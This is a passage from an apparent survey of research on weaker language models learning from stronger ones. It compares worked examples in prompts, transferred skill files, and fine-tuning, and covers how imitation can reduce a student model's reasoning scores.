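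Reasoning models have a similar problem with long worked solutions. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, with up to 32 billion weights, on the 2025 AIME and on graduate-level science questions. For each question, the prompt included R1's full reasoning traces for the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000. Every model did worse than with no examples. On the AIME, one trace lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On the science questions, one trace lowered accuracy by 1 to 5%, and three lowered it by 4 to 8%.

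Two of the five models were DeepSeek's students, which had learned to reason by training on R1's traces. That training had raised their scores, but including the same kind of text in the prompt lowered them.

Wang and colleagues found that the models often treated a new problem as if it were the one in the example. In one AIME problem, people must be seated in a row so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The example in the prompt ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model applied that rule to the new problem, which allows pairs and rules out only three in a row.

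Another illustration from Wang and colleagues is weaker. The problem is to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. They fault the model for taking from its example the idea that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions should each add up to 18, but this idea is correct. Divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. Because the digits add up to 36, the difference must be even, and it can't exceed 16, so it must be zero. Any mistake the model made on this problem was elsewhere in its solution.

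Better examples don't necessarily solve the problem. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that the worked examples supplied with standard tests significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. The most advanced model tested scored lower even with examples written by a model than with no examples. The suggested reason is that adapting to the examples' style and format distracts a model, and one that already reasons well gains little from them.

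Base models, which haven't yet been trained to reason at length, have more to gain. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), longer worked examples generally raised the scores of several base models on MATH-500. On harder problems, though, the examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers used none for those problems.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, compared long traces from three reasoning models with short examples written by people. They tested both on the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion), which aren't reasoning models. The long traces did better in 45 of 48 comparisons, but one of the exceptions was large. The instruction-trained Llama model scored 77% on school mathematics with the short examples and 82% with traces from DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight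 student, but only 62% with traces from QwQ, which made its answers nearly twice as long again.

Those comparisons leave out the score without any examples, which may matter a great deal. The instruction-trained Qwen model scored 59% on MATH-500 with short examples and at most 64% with long ones. But in the fine-tuning experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, the same model scored 84.8% before fine-tuning. Differences in the prompt or the scoring could explain some of the gap, but the long examples may partly have undone harm that the short ones did.

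The same researchers also tested wrong examples, changing either the final answers or the steps. The errors made little difference with four or five examples, but with 40 they roughly halved accuracy on school mathematics and on questions about dates. A real teacher wouldn't get every example wrong, but the result suggests that checking the teacher's answers matters more as the number of examples grows.

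### Reasoning before using the examples

A student can also lose accuracy by writing out its reasoning before applying the examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles in which the examples follow a hidden rule, such as a way of transforming a grid of symbols or translating into an invented language. The examples showed only inputs and outputs. The models were 5.1 points less accurate on average when they reasoned first than when they answered at once. On the two sets where the researchers varied the number of examples, the loss grew as the number increased.

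This seems to happen partly because the reasoning separates the examples from the answer. When Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Putting the model's reasoning before the examples instead of after them recovered much but not all of the loss.

The models were also bad at stating the rule. On one of the translation puzzles, they gave the right answer in 16.7% of cases, but in only 5.3% did they both state the rule correctly and apply it correctly. So they sometimes followed a pattern in the examples that they couldn't describe, and a wrong description could lead them away from it. This applies to rules that a model has to work out from examples, which most mathematics problems don't require.

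### Turning examples into advice

If long examples lead a reasoning model to copy, removing them before it solves the problem can help. Wang and colleagues had the model compare the example's question with the new one, list the techniques that carry over, and then solve the new problem with only that list in its prompt. GPT-4.1's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 34% without examples to 48%. With a further round of checking and revision, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student scored 12.0 points higher on the AIME and 4.8 points higher on the science questions than when it answered directly.

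A stronger model can write the advice instead. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) used four small models that can answer directly or after reasoning. They collected the programming problems on which reasoning changed the result, for better or worse. GPT-5.4-mini explained each change, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into a short set of instructions.

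For example, one task is to predict whether a piece of Python code will fail. Given code that checks whether an empty piece of text is less than zero, a small model predicted no error, although Python can't compare text with a number. With advice in its prompt to check the type of each value first, it predicted the error. It used 246 tokens for this answer, compared with 312 when it reasoned first. Faisal and colleagues report that the method works on many small models, and that advice drawn from one model's mistakes sometimes helps another.

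### Why a weak model gains less from the same file

Developers now share advice like this as skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. They often write and test these skills with a strong model. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same skill files to strong and weak models. Anthropic's spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.0% to 67.5%, but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. In six of the eight combinations of weak model and test, the weak model did worse with the original skill file than with none.

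Lan and colleagues think the strong model carries out steps the file doesn't mention. A person who writes "update the totals and save the workbook" may not tell the agent to open the saved workbook and check the cells it changed. GPT-5.4 tends to do this anyway. In one recorded run, GPT-4.1-mini stopped checking once the spreadsheet had recalculated without an error.

To repair a file, they have both models attempt the same set of about 20 tasks, leaving out any that the strong model can't solve in five tries. Another copy of the strong model breaks each run into steps and labels them, for instance as preparation, checking or recovery from an error. It then looks for steps that the weak model skipped, did carelessly or did in the wrong order. If a problem appears to be general, the strong model rewrites the relevant part of the instructions, and the weak model tries again with the new version.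 This repeats for up to six rounds, and the researchers keep the version that does best on 30 other tasks.

The table below shows the share of the gap closed, where the gap is the difference between the weak model's score without a file and the strong model's score with the original file. The strong model is GPT-5.4 for the two GPT students and a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights for the other students.

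| Weak model | Tasks | No file | Original file | Repaired file | Strong model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Spreadsheets | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 | 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Questions on Treasury documents | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 | 4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Data analysis | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 | 18% |
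| GPT-5.4-mini | Questions on Treasury documents | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Data analysis | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion weights | Spreadsheets | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | Data analysis | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 | 5% |

The repaired file beat the original every time, by between 4.7 and 23.0 points, but much of that improvement only undid harm the original file had caused. The smallest Qwen model gained 14.7 points over the original file but only 2.7 over having no file, which is four questions out of 150. On the Treasury documents, GPT-4.1-mini's gain over having no file was one question out of 70. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that clearer instructions can't give the weak model an ability it lacks.

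Their own measurements also suggest that missing steps aren't the whole explanation. They calculated how much editing it would take to turn one model's sequence of steps into the other's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). With the original spreadsheet file, GPT-5.4-mini's distance from GPT-5.4 fell from 0.227 to 0.111, even though its score dropped by 8.5 points. In four of the six cases where the original file lowered the weak model's score, its steps moved closer to the strong model's. The weak model may have attempted the right steps but done them badly.

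The repairs also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Its score on the spreadsheet tasks rose from 67.5% with the original file to 76.5% with the file repaired for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the one repaired for GPT-5.4-mini. Presumably even a strong model sometimes skips a step that isn't written down.

A skill can also contain programs, and a higher score may then come partly from the programs rather than the student. In *AgentDistill* (2025), Qiu, Juan and colleagues had a teacher write reusable tools while solving problems, then gave all the tools to students such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The students improved on questions about medical images and on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. But if a tool searches for the right combination, the student only has to call the tool at the right time.

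### Should the strongest model write the instructions?

The strongest model may not write the best skill file, since the model using it has to be able to follow it. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), models wrote skill files from their own successes and failures, then used one another's. On a test of advanced mathematics, Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, scored 33.9% without a file, 56.7% with its own, 61.8% with one by Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 73.1% with one by a Qwen model of only 4 billion weights.

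The small model's files could also lower scores sharply. With its spreadsheet file, Gemini scored 18.1%, down from 50.5%. The file included workarounds that suited the small model, such as keeping Python commands to a single line, and these stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts. Its instructions also required so many separate checks that Gemini could run out of permitted steps before finishing.

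Three of the models wrote files for the same four tests, and the average scores over those tests are less surprising. Gemma averaged 47.8 with files by the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, 56.9 with files by a 27-billion-weight Qwen model and 52.9 with files by Gemini. A 9-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 41.7, 47.5 and 45.5 with the same three sets of files. Both models scored lowest with files by the weakest of the three, but they scored highest with files by the 27-billion-weight model rather than by Gemini, the strongest.

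In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for weaker source models on a set of office and programming tasks. They used one model's recorded work to improve a file, then tested the file across models, and generally got better results when the source model was weaker. They suggest that imperfect attempts are more informative, presumably because the record of a model that succeeds at once doesn't show what can go wrong. Files based on several models' work scored highest, at 73.1%, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for files based on a single model's work.

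The two groups disagree about which models benefit most from a given file. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, stronger models often gained more. The spreadsheet file written by the 27-billion-weight Qwen model added 18.4 points for the 4-billion-weight model, 26.2 for the 9-billion-weight model and 40.9 for the 27-billion-weight model itself. Belikova and colleagues report that weaker models benefited more consistently. Their smallest Gemma model gained 4.6 points and GPT-5.4 gained 2.5, but the smaller of OpenAI's two open models gained only 0.4 while the larger gained 2.4.

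The test's design may explain much of this. In that part of their study, Belikova and colleagues had each model answer once, without tools or a second try, so a weak model had fewer chances to make mistakes in a long procedure. They also counted only the better of two versions of the file for each model, which makes harm harder to see. For instance, GPT-5.4-mini's score on data-science tasks fell from 43% to 33% with the human-written version but rose to 48% with the model-written one.

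Even a file of instructions that suits the model may not suit the job. Belikova and colleagues used project managers' tasks to refine a file of instructions for handling PDF documents, and scores on new tasks of that kind rose by 11.7 points. A second file, refined for data scientists, added 6.2 points. When they swapped the two files, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points, because project managers mostly needed summaries and data scientists needed to extract data.

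## Given the same data, does fine-tuning or prompting generalise further?

A fair comparison of fine-tuning and prompting gives the same model the same examples, once as training data and once in its prompt. Most researchers who have done this used material such as invented facts or strings of symbols rather than a stronger model's solutions. Their results help with choosing between the two methods, but are only indirect evidence of how much a weaker model can learn from a stronger one. Two studies come closer, because a stronger model wrote or helped write their data.

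### The same teacher data, used both ways

In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on MagpieMath, a collection of mathematics problems and solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-72B. Putting three examples in the prompt worked as well on new problems from the collection as fine-tuning on 5,000. Fine-tuning on more data improved accuracy further, while longer prompts reduced it. They therefore recommend prompting when examples are scarce and fine-tuning when they are plentiful.

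The significance of the 5,000-to-three ratio depends on how much the students learned from the 5,000 solutions. The students in this study were already trained assistants, and in the experiments by Shi and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning such models on R1's solutions hardly changed their scores. If the same was true here, even a small gain from the three examples would have been enough to match fine-tuning.

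The harm from long prompts is better documented. Hu and colleagues tested four student models with up to eight billion weights. As they added examples to the prompt, each model's accuracy rose and then fell. They also tested two Qwen models built for very long prompts. Accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples, although more would have fit in the prompt.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared fine-tuning and prompting on a broader skill, instruction following. The data came from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers built by using a model such as GPT-4-Turbo to list the skills the questions should combine. The students were two base models, Mistral with seven billion weights and Llama 3.1 with eight billion. They were tested on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the answers to a question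 and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10.

Fine-tuning and prompting did almost equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples, which was about all its prompt could hold. Fine-tuning continued to improve with more examples. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples. The prompting score then levelled off, but fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match it.

The results were different for follow-up questions, which are mildly out-of-distribution because every example in SkillMix is a single question with a single answer. Fine-tuning raised the score on follow-ups, and with enough data Mistral almost matched the version its developer had trained as an assistant. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the score, eventually below that of the base model with no examples.

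But this failure was partly due to the format of the examples. With three hand-written single-question examples, Llama scored 5.31 on the follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-4o extend three SkillMix examples with a follow-up question and answer. Adding these to the prompt raised the score to 6.43, and labelling the two kinds of example raised it to 6.71. A student prompted with teacher demonstrations may need examples of every format it will be tested on, whereas the fine-tuned students could handle a format that wasn't in their fine-tuning data.

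Zhao and colleagues also broke the hand-written examples into parts to see which ones the students were using. The table shows scores on the first question with three examples.

| In the prompt | Mistral, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer paired with the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
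| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Removing the questions barely reduced performance, so the examples seem mainly to have shown the students what a good answer looks like. That would explain why the benefit levelled off so early, since a model doesn't need 100 answers to pick up a format. The base models also did fairly well with no examples, provided the program always chose the most probable token (with a penalty on repetition) instead of sampling at random.

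Adding one well-chosen example helped Llama about as much as adding dozens of random ones. The researchers tried 100 SkillMix examples one at a time as a fourth example and kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score, which raised Llama's score from 6.95 to 7.61. However, they used the same test to choose the example and to measure the gain. On another test, AlpacaEval, the same method raised Llama's win rate from 7.3% to 8.6% but lowered Mistral's from 8.2% to 7.5%.

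### Facts that work in only one direction

A student may need to use what it has learned in a form that did not appear in the data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with invented facts, which no model could have seen in pretraining. They either fine-tuned their main model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a collection of facts or put the collection in its prompt, then asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but did not appear among them.

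The clearest result comes from a collection of 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, which other researchers had made to study what they called the "reversal curse". Suppose the training data says that Daphne Barrington is the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. The test then gives the description and asks for the name, with three other celebrities' names as wrong options. Anyone who had understood the sentence could answer. But the imitation loss trains the model to predict later tokens from earlier ones, so this sentence raises only the first of these two probabilities:

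$$P_\theta(\text{description} \mid \text{name}) \qquad\qquad P_\theta(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$$

Answering the question depends on the second probability, which concerns a different piece of text from the first, and no term in the loss links the two. A model with the sentence in its prompt has a much easier task, because it can find the description there and read the name beside it.

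With the whole collection in its prompt, Gemini got nearly every reversed question right. After fine-tuning on the collection, it got almost none right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. This is because the training data also included a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The fine-tuned model had learned to put those names after a description, whatever the description said. The score near zero therefore reflects this habit as well as an inability to answer reversed questions. If the wrong options had come only from the first group, the score might have been closer to 25%.

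The same problem could affect a student that learns facts from a teacher. If the teacher's answers mention that a composer was born in Graz, a student trained to imitate them may be able to answer a question about the composer's birthplace but not one about composers from Graz.

### Reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories

Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on other collections than it did with the celebrities. In one, Lampinen and colleagues wrote 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The made-up words may partly explain the smaller advantage, because the prompted model also became much less accurate on the celebrity collection when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

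Another collection tested syllogisms. The model had to infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp, choosing from six statements. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance and prompting did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may have picked up word associations, which happen to give the right answer for some syllogisms but not for most.

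The largest collection described 110 kinds of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The facts had the structure of real ones (dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded), but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The fine-tuned model could answer some reversed questions about this collection, and related facts may have helped it. For example, a model that has read that birds include eagles could also infer that eagles are birds from a separate statement that eagles have wings. Prompting was still clearly better on reversals and syllogisms, and slightly better on rephrased versions of the training facts.

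On held-out categories it had almost no advantage. The articles gave only one fact about each of these categories, which was the larger category it belonged to. It is as if a reader learned only that a kestrel is a bird and had to work out everything else about kestrels from what other articles said about birds. This was hard with either method.

In this last comparison, the prompt contained only about an eighth of the articles used for fine-tuning, because longer prompts confused the model. Some facts appeared in several articles, so less information was lost, and the prompted model still did better overall. Since all the models were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the size of the advantage could differ in other model families.

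### Putting the inferences into the training data

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt but not from its weights, it can write out the inference first and then be trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, they showed a language model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals, giving the example that "trillips are taller than zax" leads to "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they put all the articles in the prompt and asked the model what one article implied in combination with the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original text plus these inferences.

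Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as prompting on the celebrities, and better on the syllogisms and in many of the tests on the large collection. Generating the inferences also takes computing time only once, during preparation.

In the celebrity example, this works because training on a sentence that begins with the film and ends with "Daphne Barrington" raises the probability of her name given the film, which is what the question depends on. The fine-tuned model has memorised reversals worked out in advance rather than learned to reverse facts, so it may fail on kinds of inference that the data leaves out. A teacher could presumably write out the inferences that a weaker student can't draw, which would make its demonstrations more useful than the bare facts.

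The remedy is less well established for procedures than for facts. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative but follows different rules. For example, it turns $35^x \cdot \sin x$ into

$$\sin x \cdot 35^x + x^{35} \cdot \text{meep}\, x$$

Prompting was better with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the number grew, while fine-tuning steadily improved. The model trained on eight examples did better when a remark came before each answer, for example that the expression multiplies an exponential function by a trigonometric one. A program wrote these remarks using the true rules. Remarks from a language model didn't help, and neither did the program's remarks when they came after the answer. The benefit may therefore come from the model writing the remark before it answers, as it would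 a reasoning trace.

### Where fine-tuning does as well or better

By 2023 several studies had reported that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning, but they had often compared a prompted GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, with much smaller fine-tuned models. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on models of the same size, using seven of Meta's OPT models that ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights.

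Each model got 16 examples of a task in which it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test used pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, so a model that only checks for shared words gets them wrong. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer."

Among models of the same size, fine-tuning was 8 to 12 points more accurate than prompting on this test for those with 6.7 and 13 billion weights. For models below 3 billion, the two methods differed by at most about three points. The earlier studies had compared larger prompted models with smaller fine-tuned ones, which could reverse the result. With examples from one of the two datasets, a prompted model with 30 billion weights beat a fine-tuned one with 350 million by nine points.

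At 30 billion weights, fine-tuning and prompting generalised about equally well when the researchers chose the version of the fine-tuned model that did best on ordinary examples. They conclude that fine-tuning generalises better at this size too, but their main results use the version that scored best on the out-of-distribution test. That gives fine-tuning an advantage a user wouldn't normally have, although 50 test examples were enough to make the choice.

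The results also come from models that were poor at using examples. With examples from the larger dataset, most of the prompted OPT models did little better out of distribution than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Mosbach and colleagues showed that fine-tuning need not generalise badly, but their results are weaker evidence about a student that can make good use of a prompt.

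*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial languages made of meaningless symbols to get a cleaner test. A small grammar generates the strings of each language. One rule, for example, allows either 987 or 87 in a certain slot, and higher-level rules determine the order of the slots. The languages don't appear in any model's pretraining data, and a program can check whether any string is legal.

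They tested 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each model saw between 1 and 1,024 strings, as training data or, as far as they fitted, in its prompt. The researchers then compared the loss the model assigned to new legal strings with the loss it assigned to illegal strings that differed from legal ones by a single edit. The score is the chance that the legal string gets the lower loss:

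$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(\text{legal}) < \text{loss}(\text{illegal})\big)$$

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Using this score avoids directly comparing the fine-tuned and prompted models' losses, which could differ for reasons unrelated to the language.

Fine-tuning did better than prompting for most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. Prompting was much less reliable. With up to 32 strings, which every model's prompt could hold, Mistral 7B and several Qwen models scored at least 0.75, but Llama 3.1 8B scored below 0.6.

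For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new languages without further examples. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well. Both could handle the language with one changed rule, but neither did well on the others.

This tie is consistent with the results on reversals because the tests measure different things. The fact linking Daphne Barrington to her film determines the right answer to the reversed question, so a better learner should find it. The original strings contain no information about which rules the researchers will change, so even a model that had learned the first language perfectly would have little basis for judging a distant one, whether it had learned through fine-tuning or prompting.

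### Why the studies disagree

"Out-of-distribution" means something different in almost every one of these studies. Prompting does best when the answer follows logically from text in the prompt. Fine-tuning does best when new tasks have the same structure as the examples and there are enough examples to learn that structure. It can also generalise to a different format, as with Zhao and colleagues' follow-up questions.

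Which method generalises further also depends on the number of examples. A few in the prompt are often enough to show a model which task it faces and what an answer should look like. Most examples added after that help little, whereas fine-tuning can keep producing small improvements with thousands. Fine-tuning overtook prompting after about 50 examples for Zhao and colleagues' Mistral model but only after thousands for their Llama model, so no single threshold fits all the results.

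Tasks with many possible answers are an exception to the early plateau. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that held almost entire training sets. Their main result, as summarised in The Decoder's *Massive prompts can outperform fine-tuning for LLMs, researchers find*, is that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt can work better than fine-tuning, especially on such tasks. If a bank sorts customers' messages into 80 categories, 20 examples leave at least 60 categories without one, so further examples still add information. A short prompt can also provide that information if its examples are picked for their relevance to each question, as in the experiments with retrieved teacher steps.

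A weak student may not be able to use a prompt that helps a strong one. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated their tests on the large collection with a smaller version of Gemini, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Fine-tuning on the added inferences still worked best. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect in board games, where models could consult up to three of their own earlier games. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights won 30% of its games of draughts without these records and 11% with them. One with 32 billion weights won 60% of its games of Stratego without them and 80% with them, though this is a difference of only four wins because each test had 20 games.

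Size alone doesn't reliably predict how well a model learns from examples in its prompt. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, Mistral's 7-billion-weight model made better use of examples than its 12-billion-weight model. Keeping the grammar but replacing the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining data hurt prompting badly and fine-tuning much less. A student could therefore have trouble with a teacher's examples in an unfamiliar notation even if it handles similar examples in ordinary text.

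Some of the disagreement comes from how long researchers fine-tuned their models. Ghosh and colleagues point out that some studies that favoured prompting had made only one to five passes through the training data. They allowed 50 passes and kept the best result, which came after a median of about eight passes for Llama 2 but 37 for Llama 3, so a study of Llama 3 that stopped after five would have underestimated fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues generally trained for at most 1,000 steps with up to 16 examples each, which is fewer than five passes through the 3,600 celebrity descriptions. More passes would have done little to fix the reversals, since each one trains the same direction again, but they might have changed the smaller differences on other tests.

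It makes sense to start by putting a handful of the teacher's demonstrations in the prompt and measuring the result. If there are thousands of demonstrations and the tasks resemble them, fine-tuning will probably do better. If the student must combine facts or use them in new ways, the training data should spell out those uses. The two methods can also be combined by fine-tuning on prompts that already contain examples. *Fine-tuned In-Context Learners* (2025) reports that this consistently matches and often beats either method alone.

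### What changes inside the model

Two models can give equally accurate answers while processing the questions differently. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in a task with two possible answers. The model must label a pair of whole numbers below 100 as "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points on a square, a straight line separates the two labels, and the model has to find that line from examples.

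Llama 3 with eight billion weights learned the task about equally well and equally fast from fine-tuning and from examples in its prompt, but it made different mistakes. With examples in its prompt, it was biased toward splitting the square along its diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. It also tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with one of the examples. The fine-tuned model had some of the same biases, but the one toward the diagonal was weaker. Confavreux and colleagues think the prompted model relies more on tendencies from pretraining.

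The model could follow the order of the examples instead of doing the task. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation, so it gave every new pair the same label regardless of the numbers. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. Shuffling the examples easily avoids this problem, but the result shows that the model may follow a pattern in the demonstrations that their author never intended.

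The researchers then compared the model's internal activity on all 10,000 possible pairs, using the cosine measure described earlier for embeddings. In the early layers, the activity looked similar whether the model was fine-tuned or prompted. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, it had collapsed into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label, and most of the information about the particular numbers seemed to be lost. In the prompted model, different pairs produced different activity in every layer. The same difference between fine-tuning and prompting appeared in a Qwen model with eight billion weights.

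Training only a small addition to the weights (LoRA) made the collapse milder, but the model's activity still resembled ordinary fine-tuning more than prompting. The collapse also occurred when the researchers froze the final layer, which converts the model's activity into token probabilities. They suggest that discarding details the label doesn't need could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well from a few examples. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it, because fine-tuning and prompting were about equally accurate in that experiment.

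A model trained on a task with two labels can also lose most other information without doing worse on the task. A student that imitates a teacher's solution has to predict hundreds or thousands of tokens, many of which depend on the details of the problem, so training on full solutions may preserve much more information than training on labels. Testing this would require repeating the same measurements on a student trained on reasoning traces.

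## Does imitation damage what the student could already do?

Several of the students described so far scored lower after imitation than before, mostly on the kind of task they had trained on. Imitation can also lower scores on tasks that have little to do with the training data. In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned a range of models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests, and some students became much worse at competition mathematics.

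### Everyday requests and hard mathematics

The researchers used LoRA to train each student on one teacher's answers to requests from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. The students were mainly Qwen and Llama models, and the teachers ranged from a Llama model with eight billion weights to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers then gave each student 200 problems from each of four tests: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

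Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held up. On the two mathematics tests, some students did much worse and others hardly changed, depending on the pair of models. The losses on MATH-500 were larger on harder problems. Removing the few simple mathematics questions from the training data made no difference. The training seems to have affected the students' reasoning more than their knowledge, since an MMLU answer is a single letter while an olympiad problem takes a long chain of working.

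A follow-up, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026), measured such losses. GPT-4.1 answered a set of questions, and different models then rewrote the answers. Before training, the student, a Qwen model with four billion weights, scored about 73% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Its score fell to 57–60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, but only to 67–69% after training on its own rewrites. On MMLU, which model had rewritten the answers made no clear difference. On mathematics problems, the student lost accuracy whichever model had rewritten them, so part of the damage there may come from fine-tuning itself.

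A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion weights, fell from 70% to 48% on GPQA Diamond after training on nearly 10,000 of Claude Opus's reasoning traces and answers. Many of its errors were failures to answer at all. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the share of questions the model answered fell from about 98% to 71%, and its score fell to 50.5%. Counting only the questions each model answered, both get about 71% right:

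$$\frac{70}{0.98} \approx 71 \qquad\qquad \frac{50.5}{0.71} \approx 71$$

The student reasoned worse than the original model, as well as finishing less often. The questions it finished were the easier ones, and the original model did better on those same questions. A higher length limit probably wouldn't have helped, because when the student did answer, it usually answered early.

### Why would a better teacher make a student worse?

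The May experiments tested four explanations. One is that a student copies its teacher's level of ability along with its wording, so a weak teacher makes it worse. This may be partly right, since training on answers from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics, tended to do a lot of harm. But Qwen students also got worse when they trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. A line fitted to the students' losses and the differences in ability between student and teacher predicted a substantial loss even for a teacher exactly as good as the student.

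Another possibility is that the teacher's text is so improbable to the student that learning it disrupts the weights. Perplexity is a common measure of this. It is the exponential of the average imitation loss over the $N$ tokens of a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the student is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. In the May experiments, the perplexity of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher had a higher perplexity than the chat answers, but training students on them did much less harm.

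The follow-up complicates this result. When de la Fuente and Conmy compared four models as rewriters, the more improbable their text was to the student, the more damage it did. When they left out of the loss the 5% of Claude Opus's tokens that were most improbable to the 32-billion-weight student, its GPQA score after training was 63% instead of 48%. The benefit was smaller when they trained all the weights (57% instead of 51%). Apparently, a small number of very improbable tokens can cause much of the damage, even if a text's average perplexity is a poor guide to how much it does. The number lists would be an exception because they contain no reasoning for the student to copy.

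The third possible explanation, that fine-tuning simply adds noise to the weights, doesn't fit the results, because noise should make the student do worse whatever the prompt. The researchers trained students on an equal mixture of the students' own answers, labelled as mode A, and a teacher's answers, labelled as mode B. At test time, the students did worse with the mode B label in the prompt but not with the mode A label.

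The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that imitation pushes a student into a style of reasoning it isn't good at. Style here includes how a model breaks up a problem, when it checks a step and which notation it uses. Qwen models, for example, set out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas until they were trained on the small Llama model's chat answers. Reinforcement learning had trained them to solve problems in their own style, so they had little practice in Llama's.

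Students can take on such habits thoroughly. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) counted how often a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights went back on an earlier step. The rate fell from 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens to 0.27 after training on 40,000 traces from Kimi K3, which themselves averaged 0.23. The traces may not show how Kimi K3 normally reasons, since it had seen the correct answers and its prompt asked for concise traces.

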